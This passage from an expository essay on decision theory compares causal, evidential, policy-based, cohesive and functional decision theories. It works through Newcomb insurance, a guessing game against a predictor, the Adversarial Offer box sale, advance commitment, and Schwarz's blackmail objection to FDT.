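Neal gives a different reason to doubt some of the problems that critics use against CDT. The argument concerns Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, which closely resembles the example with boxes and a bet that Spencer adapted from him. In Ahmed's problem, the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the player to take it alone and nothing otherwise, and the second box is always empty. The bets pay as before. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25. The predictor must again be right more than 75% of the time.

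If she follows CDT and chooses a whole plan at the start, only two plans are worth considering, because each of the others pays less than one of these whatever the prediction was:

| Plan | Predicted one box | Predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The second plan is better if she thinks there is a more than 50% chance that the predictor expected one box. But leaning towards that plan is evidence that the predictor expected both boxes, which makes the first plan better. Leaning towards the first plan has the opposite effect.

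Neal asks what she would do if the rules forbade her to toss a coin. Suppose a display shows her current choice, and she can change it by pressing a button. A bell rings when about ten minutes remain, but she can't tell exactly when the time will run out. Whatever the display shows at the end is final. Each time she notices that her current choice looks worse than the alternative, she presses the button. After a while she is switching back and forth often, and her final choice depends on exactly when she last pressed the button. A stray thought about dinner or the discomfort of her chair could change that choice.

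If the predictor can't foresee that timing, her choice is independent of the prediction. Let *p* be the probability that the predictor expected one box and *t* the probability that she ends up with one:

accuracy = *p* × *t* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)

The player keeps switching only if the plans look equally good to her, which requires *p* = 1/2. The predictor's accuracy is then 1/2 whatever *t* is, but the problem requires more than 75%. Neal concludes that nobody could stage the problem without simulating the player's thoughts in detail. On this view, CDT leads her to randomise, so a rule against randomising would stop her from following CDT.

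Neal says it would be interesting to see whether the argument also shows that the Adversarial Offer is unrealisable, but does not attempt this. The first step is easy for the guessing game. A player at deliberative equilibrium has *q* = 1/2, and if an unforeseeable last press settles her word, her word matches the prediction half the time. Each guess is then really worth 1 on average, so she is right to play.

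It is harder to show that every follower of CDT would end up in this position. The player with the button keeps switching because she can change her choice until the end. In the guessing game, she answers once and cannot change her answer. CDT allows her to pick by habit at equilibrium, so she could still follow the theory under a rule against using coins, and the predictor would only have to know her habit.

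The argument also works only if the player is completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that their seller can profit whenever she predicts better than chance, if she sets the prize accordingly. People who switch between options may still have habits, such as returning to their first choice or pausing longer on one option, and the rock-paper-scissors records suggest that such habits survive even when people try to hide them. Neal allows that one could change the payoffs in Newcomb insurance to suit a less accurate predictor, and treats it as an empirical question whether the predictor would still be right more than half the time. If so, a follower of CDT will still take bets that lose her money on average, though the losses may be very small.

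Neither the button nor the uncomfortable chair protects a deterministic program in a closed environment from being predicted. Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a wavering human being well enough, because the wavering would magnify the smallest error in the simulation. An exact duplicate of a program has no such errors, so if the original switches its answer forty times and stops on "one", the duplicate does the same.

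## Committing in advance to a plan

A perfect predictor writes down whatever the player is going to say. She can influence what it writes only if she commits to a plan before it examines her, so CDT's advice about the same commitment depends on when she makes it. A player who can bind herself early enough avoids Armstrong's endless losses, and philosophers have proposed several theories for players who can't.

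### When a commitment is a cause

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two offers. One binds an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, and takes effect before the predictor predicts her choice. The other binds her not to smoke, in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. In each case, the act she would give up is evidence of a bad outcome. A follower of CDT accepts the first offer because it makes her much more likely to get the million. She rejects the second because she would lose the pleasure of smoking without becoming any less likely to get cancer.

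A commitment can causally affect the prediction only if it comes before the predictor collects its information, which may happen earlier than the prediction itself. Suppose the predictor copies a program's source code on Monday and works out its prediction on Wednesday. A commitment on Sunday can change the code that the predictor copies. Because a commitment on Tuesday comes too late to change the copy, CDT treats the prediction as independent of it, even if the predictor could foresee the commitment from the code.

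### The plans available before round one

Suppose the predictor examines the player only after the game begins, and she can commit herself just before that. Her commitment then precedes every prediction, so its causal value includes the predictor's response. Against a perfect predictor, her plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Causal value before round one |
|---|---|
| Leave at once | 0 |
| Follow a fixed list of *n* guesses, then leave | −*n* |
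| Follow a fixed list forever | Loses without limit |
| Toss an unforeseeable coin once, then leave | 1 |
| Toss it up to three times, then leave | 1.75 |
| Toss it until she wins | 2 |

The coin plans assume that the predictor foresees the tosses but not their results, and does not penalise tossing. CDT recommends that the player commit to tossing the coin until she wins if she has such a coin, and to leaving if she does not. EDT ranks these plans in the same order.

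She would also pay to bind herself in advance. Without a commitment, a player whose reasoning settles on a two-thirds chance of guessing loses 2 on average. If she would otherwise choose her words herself, a binding promise to leave is therefore worth up to 2 to her, and a binding promise to use the coin is worth up to 4. Once the prediction for a round has been made, she would not pay anything to toss the coin in that round.

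If her first chance to commit comes just after the first prediction, she can still influence the later ones. Without a coin, she commits to leaving from round two onwards, which makes the continuation value *V* equal to 0. Some guess in round one is then worth at least 1, so she guesses, loses 1 and leaves. With a coin, she commits to tossing it from round two onwards, which makes *V* equal to 2. At *q* = 1/2:

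causal value of choosing a word now and tossing later = 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1 + 2) = 2

Tossing the coin in round one too would have the same value, 2, so CDT allows her to choose a word instead. If she does, she loses the first round and her average total is 1 rather than 2. With or without the coin, she can lose 1 unit by committing one prediction too late.

Any commitment the player makes may come too late. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. She can't influence the prediction, so under CDT she takes both boxes even if she can bind herself. A predictor in the guessing game could likewise write out its list of words before the player's birth. Some plan to guess once and then leave would always look worth at least 1 to her, so she would never commit to leaving immediately.

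### Without the power to commit

A commitment needs something that holds the player to it, such as a contract with a penalty large enough to deter her from breaking it. Meacham distinguishes this kind of binding, which gives an agent additional options, from the strength of will to carry out a plan. Willpower alone doesn't help a follower of CDT, because if she carried out a plan to leave when CDT recommended guessing, she would no longer be following CDT.

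A defender of CDT might therefore blame the player's losses on her inability to bind herself. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory in this way against the Satan's Apple case, which Meacham discusses. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, with infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others, so she accepts them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself, she would accept a large finite number of pieces and stop.

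Meacham rejects the defence. An agent who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different decision, and a theory's success there doesn't excuse its failure in the original one. Some theories, including EDT in the guessing game, let an agent avoid the loss without binding herself. The excuse would be reasonable if none did.

### Acting as if one had committed

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified version of CDT, which they call policy-CDT, in which the agent follows the plan she would have committed to if she had been able to. If we imagine the commitment being made before round one, a player who follows policy-CDT leaves the guessing game immediately, or tosses the coin if she has a suitable one.

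Several earlier theories resemble it. In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent adopts a plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, even if she would now prefer something else had she not adopted it. David Gauthier evaluates dispositions to choose, and calls a disposition rational if its holder can expect to do at least as well with it as with any other. Justin Fisher develops a version of this idea in *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*. He thinks intuitions about cases can't settle whether his theory is better than CDT, and defends it by arguing that it better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality.

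Meacham's own proposal, cohesive decision theory, requires neither willpower nor an earlier plan. A strategy here is a complete set of instructions, with one act for every decision the agent might face. The theory values each strategy using her initial credences and utilities:

cohesive value of a strategy = the sum, over all possible worlds *w*, of initial P(*w*, supposing the strategy) × initial u(*w*)

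The agent should do whatever the best strategy prescribes for her present situation. She can still use what she has learned, because a strategy may prescribe different acts for different evidence. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how we calculate probabilities supposing she follows a given strategy.

Meacham acknowledges that such theories sometimes give odd advice. An alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so these theories tell her to go. The same could happen if someone offered the player 0.50 just to sit down at the guessing game. The best strategy would be to take the money and leave, but a player who expects to start guessing once she sits down would be wiser to stay away.

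### Policy-CDT and the box sale

In the Opt-Out version of the box sale, a follower of ordinary CDT pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer. A follower of policy-CDT compares whole plans instead. The table shows each plan's value on Monday, after the seller has made her prediction, for a buyer who thinks each box is equally likely to be the full one. The last column shows his average result if the seller's predictions are 75% accurate.

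| Plan | Causal value on Monday | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay to opt out | −$0.20 | −$0.20 |
| Don't pay, buy nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Don't pay, buy B1 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |
| Don't pay, buy B2 | $0.50 | −$0.25 |

Buying nothing is better than opting out whatever the boxes contain, so Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that policy-CDT rejects the opt-out. By rejecting it, the buyer avoids a certain loss. But if he compares the plans on Monday, buying a box has the highest causal value. He then buys one on Tuesday and loses $0.25 on average, five cents more than the opt-out fee.

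Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that policy-CDT also makes no difference to the original Adversarial Offer. The buyer makes only one decision, so choosing a plan is the same as choosing an act, and some purchase still looks worth at least $0.50. To avoid the loss, he would have to choose his plan as if the seller had not yet made the prediction and could still be influenced by a commitment to buy nothing.

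### The peppermint and the buyer's wife

Policy-CDT therefore has to specify how far back the agent should go. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the rule that she should follow the plan that CDT would have recommended committing to before the first decision in the scenario. They describe an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint. On Friday a predictor scans her brain, and on Saturday she faces Newcomb's problem. Before the peppermint decision, she could have influenced Friday's scan by committing to take one box, so under policy-CDT she should take one box on Saturday.

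Without the peppermint, her first decision is Saturday's choice, which comes after the scan, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. A trivial choice about a sweet has changed the advice about a million dollars, which Oesterheld and Conitzer think a causal decision theorist may find unacceptable. The guessing game has the same problem if the predictor makes its first prediction before the player's first decision. Policy-CDT then recommends guessing once and leaving, for a total of −1. If she had decided about a peppermint before the predictor examined her, policy-CDT would recommend leaving at once.

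Meacham's theory can avoid this difficulty. He suggests that an agent's "initial" credences could be those she ought to have with no evidence, so the theory doesn't depend on when she made her first decision. However, the causal version still can't help an agent whose predictor acted before she was born, because none of her strategies could have influenced the prediction.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's other difficulty arises when two people make the decisions. Suppose the buyer's wife decides on Monday whether to pay the $0.20, and the buyer decides on Tuesday whether to buy a box. They share a bank account, have the same beliefs and follow the same decision theory. If that theory is ordinary CDT, she pays. She also pays under policy-CDT if each of them plans only for themselves, because each has only one decision to plan and she foresees his purchase. The couple would need to plan as a single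 agent to avoid the fee, and Oesterheld and Conitzer do not know how policy-CDT should apply to this case. Meacham outlines a rule that could cover the couple, in which one global strategy assigns instructions to every possible agent and each person follows their own part.

### Leaving without a commitment

Under functional decision theory (FDT), the agent treats her choice as the output of her decision procedure and asks which output would have the best results. She does not ask what she would have committed to. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend FDT, compare the agent and her predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the world. Both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048, though neither causes the other's answer. If the predictor has an accurate model of the agent, then when she imagines her procedure giving a different answer, she imagines the model giving that answer too.

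In one round against a perfect predictor, this reasoning gives the following values:

if her procedure outputs "zero", the prediction is "zero" and she gets −1

if it outputs "one", the prediction is "one" and she gets −1

if it outputs "leave", she gets 0

She therefore leaves in round one. She doesn't need to commit in advance, even if the predictor modelled her before she was born. If she has a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, and the predictor doesn't penalise tossing it, a toss is worth 1 under FDT, so she tosses until she wins.

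For a less accurate predictor, we can follow Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of Newcomb's problem, in which an agent who considers taking one box supposes there is a 99% chance that it contains the million. Each guess is then worth 3 − 4*a*, as under EDT.

FDT and EDT may disagree if the predictor does not model the player's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares say an FDT follower smokes in the lesion case, because the lesion does not evaluate her decision and the correlation is merely statistical. Neal's predictor, who sorts townspeople into categories by their origins or reading, seems closer to the lesion in this respect. If so, a player following FDT would hold *q* fixed, as under CDT, and would guess in a single round, even when she would leave under EDT. The boundary is not sharp, since Yudkowsky and Soares also count a set of notes about the agent as a representation of her.

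### Useful dispositions and rational choices

Even if it is useful to be disposed to leave, a critic can deny that this makes leaving rational once the prediction is in place. Schwarz raises this kind of objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* with an example about blackmail. Someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. She will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone in future. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should refuse, because a blackmailer who is good at predicting people would probably have left her alone if she were the kind of person who refuses. Schwarz thinks this is irrelevant, since she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid the threat. He calls the advice insane, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

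Schwarz distinguishes two ways of measuring success. People who would refuse to pay receive fewer threats, so an engineer designing a selfish agent for a world like ours might do well to give it FDT. But among people who have already received a threat, those who pay do better. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, draws a similar distinction between experiments. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes does better if the experimenter varies the act and keeps the prediction fixed, while taking one box does better if the experimenter varies the decision theory people follow. Greene defends the second kind of experiment as a way to judge theories of rational choice. Schwarz does not think such success makes FDT's advice correct.

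In another of Schwarz's examples, the disposition is not useful either. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He believes his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A follower of CDT in his position would not have children and would have a much better life.

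Schwarz also argues that an engineer could get many of FDT's benefits by changing what an agent cares about. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer will refuse to pay. This works less well in the guessing game. Suppose the player hates being outguessed so much that she loses 5 instead of 1 on each match. At *q* = 1/2, a guess is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 5 = −1, so she leaves. But she still guesses in a single round if she is more than 62.5% confident of the prediction, and with a prize above 5 she would guess whatever her credence.

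The blackmail objection is also weaker against leaving the game. A person who refuses the blackmailer does worse than someone who pays in the same situation. But a player who leaves gets 0, which is better than the −1 that a player facing the same prediction gets by making the predicted guess. Schwarz could reply that the other guess would have won 3, but his preferred version of CDT recommends neither guess. One can also advise leaving without accepting what FDT says about blackmail.

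Schwarz's formal objection also applies to the guessing game. If FDT recommends leaving, then to work out the value of "zero" the player must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from such a false assumption, including that the predictor wrote "one" and she won 3. Yudkowsky and Soares intend her to suppose that the predictor's model changes along with her procedure, but Schwarz objects that they give no general method for working out what else would change. Schwarz says they acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory.
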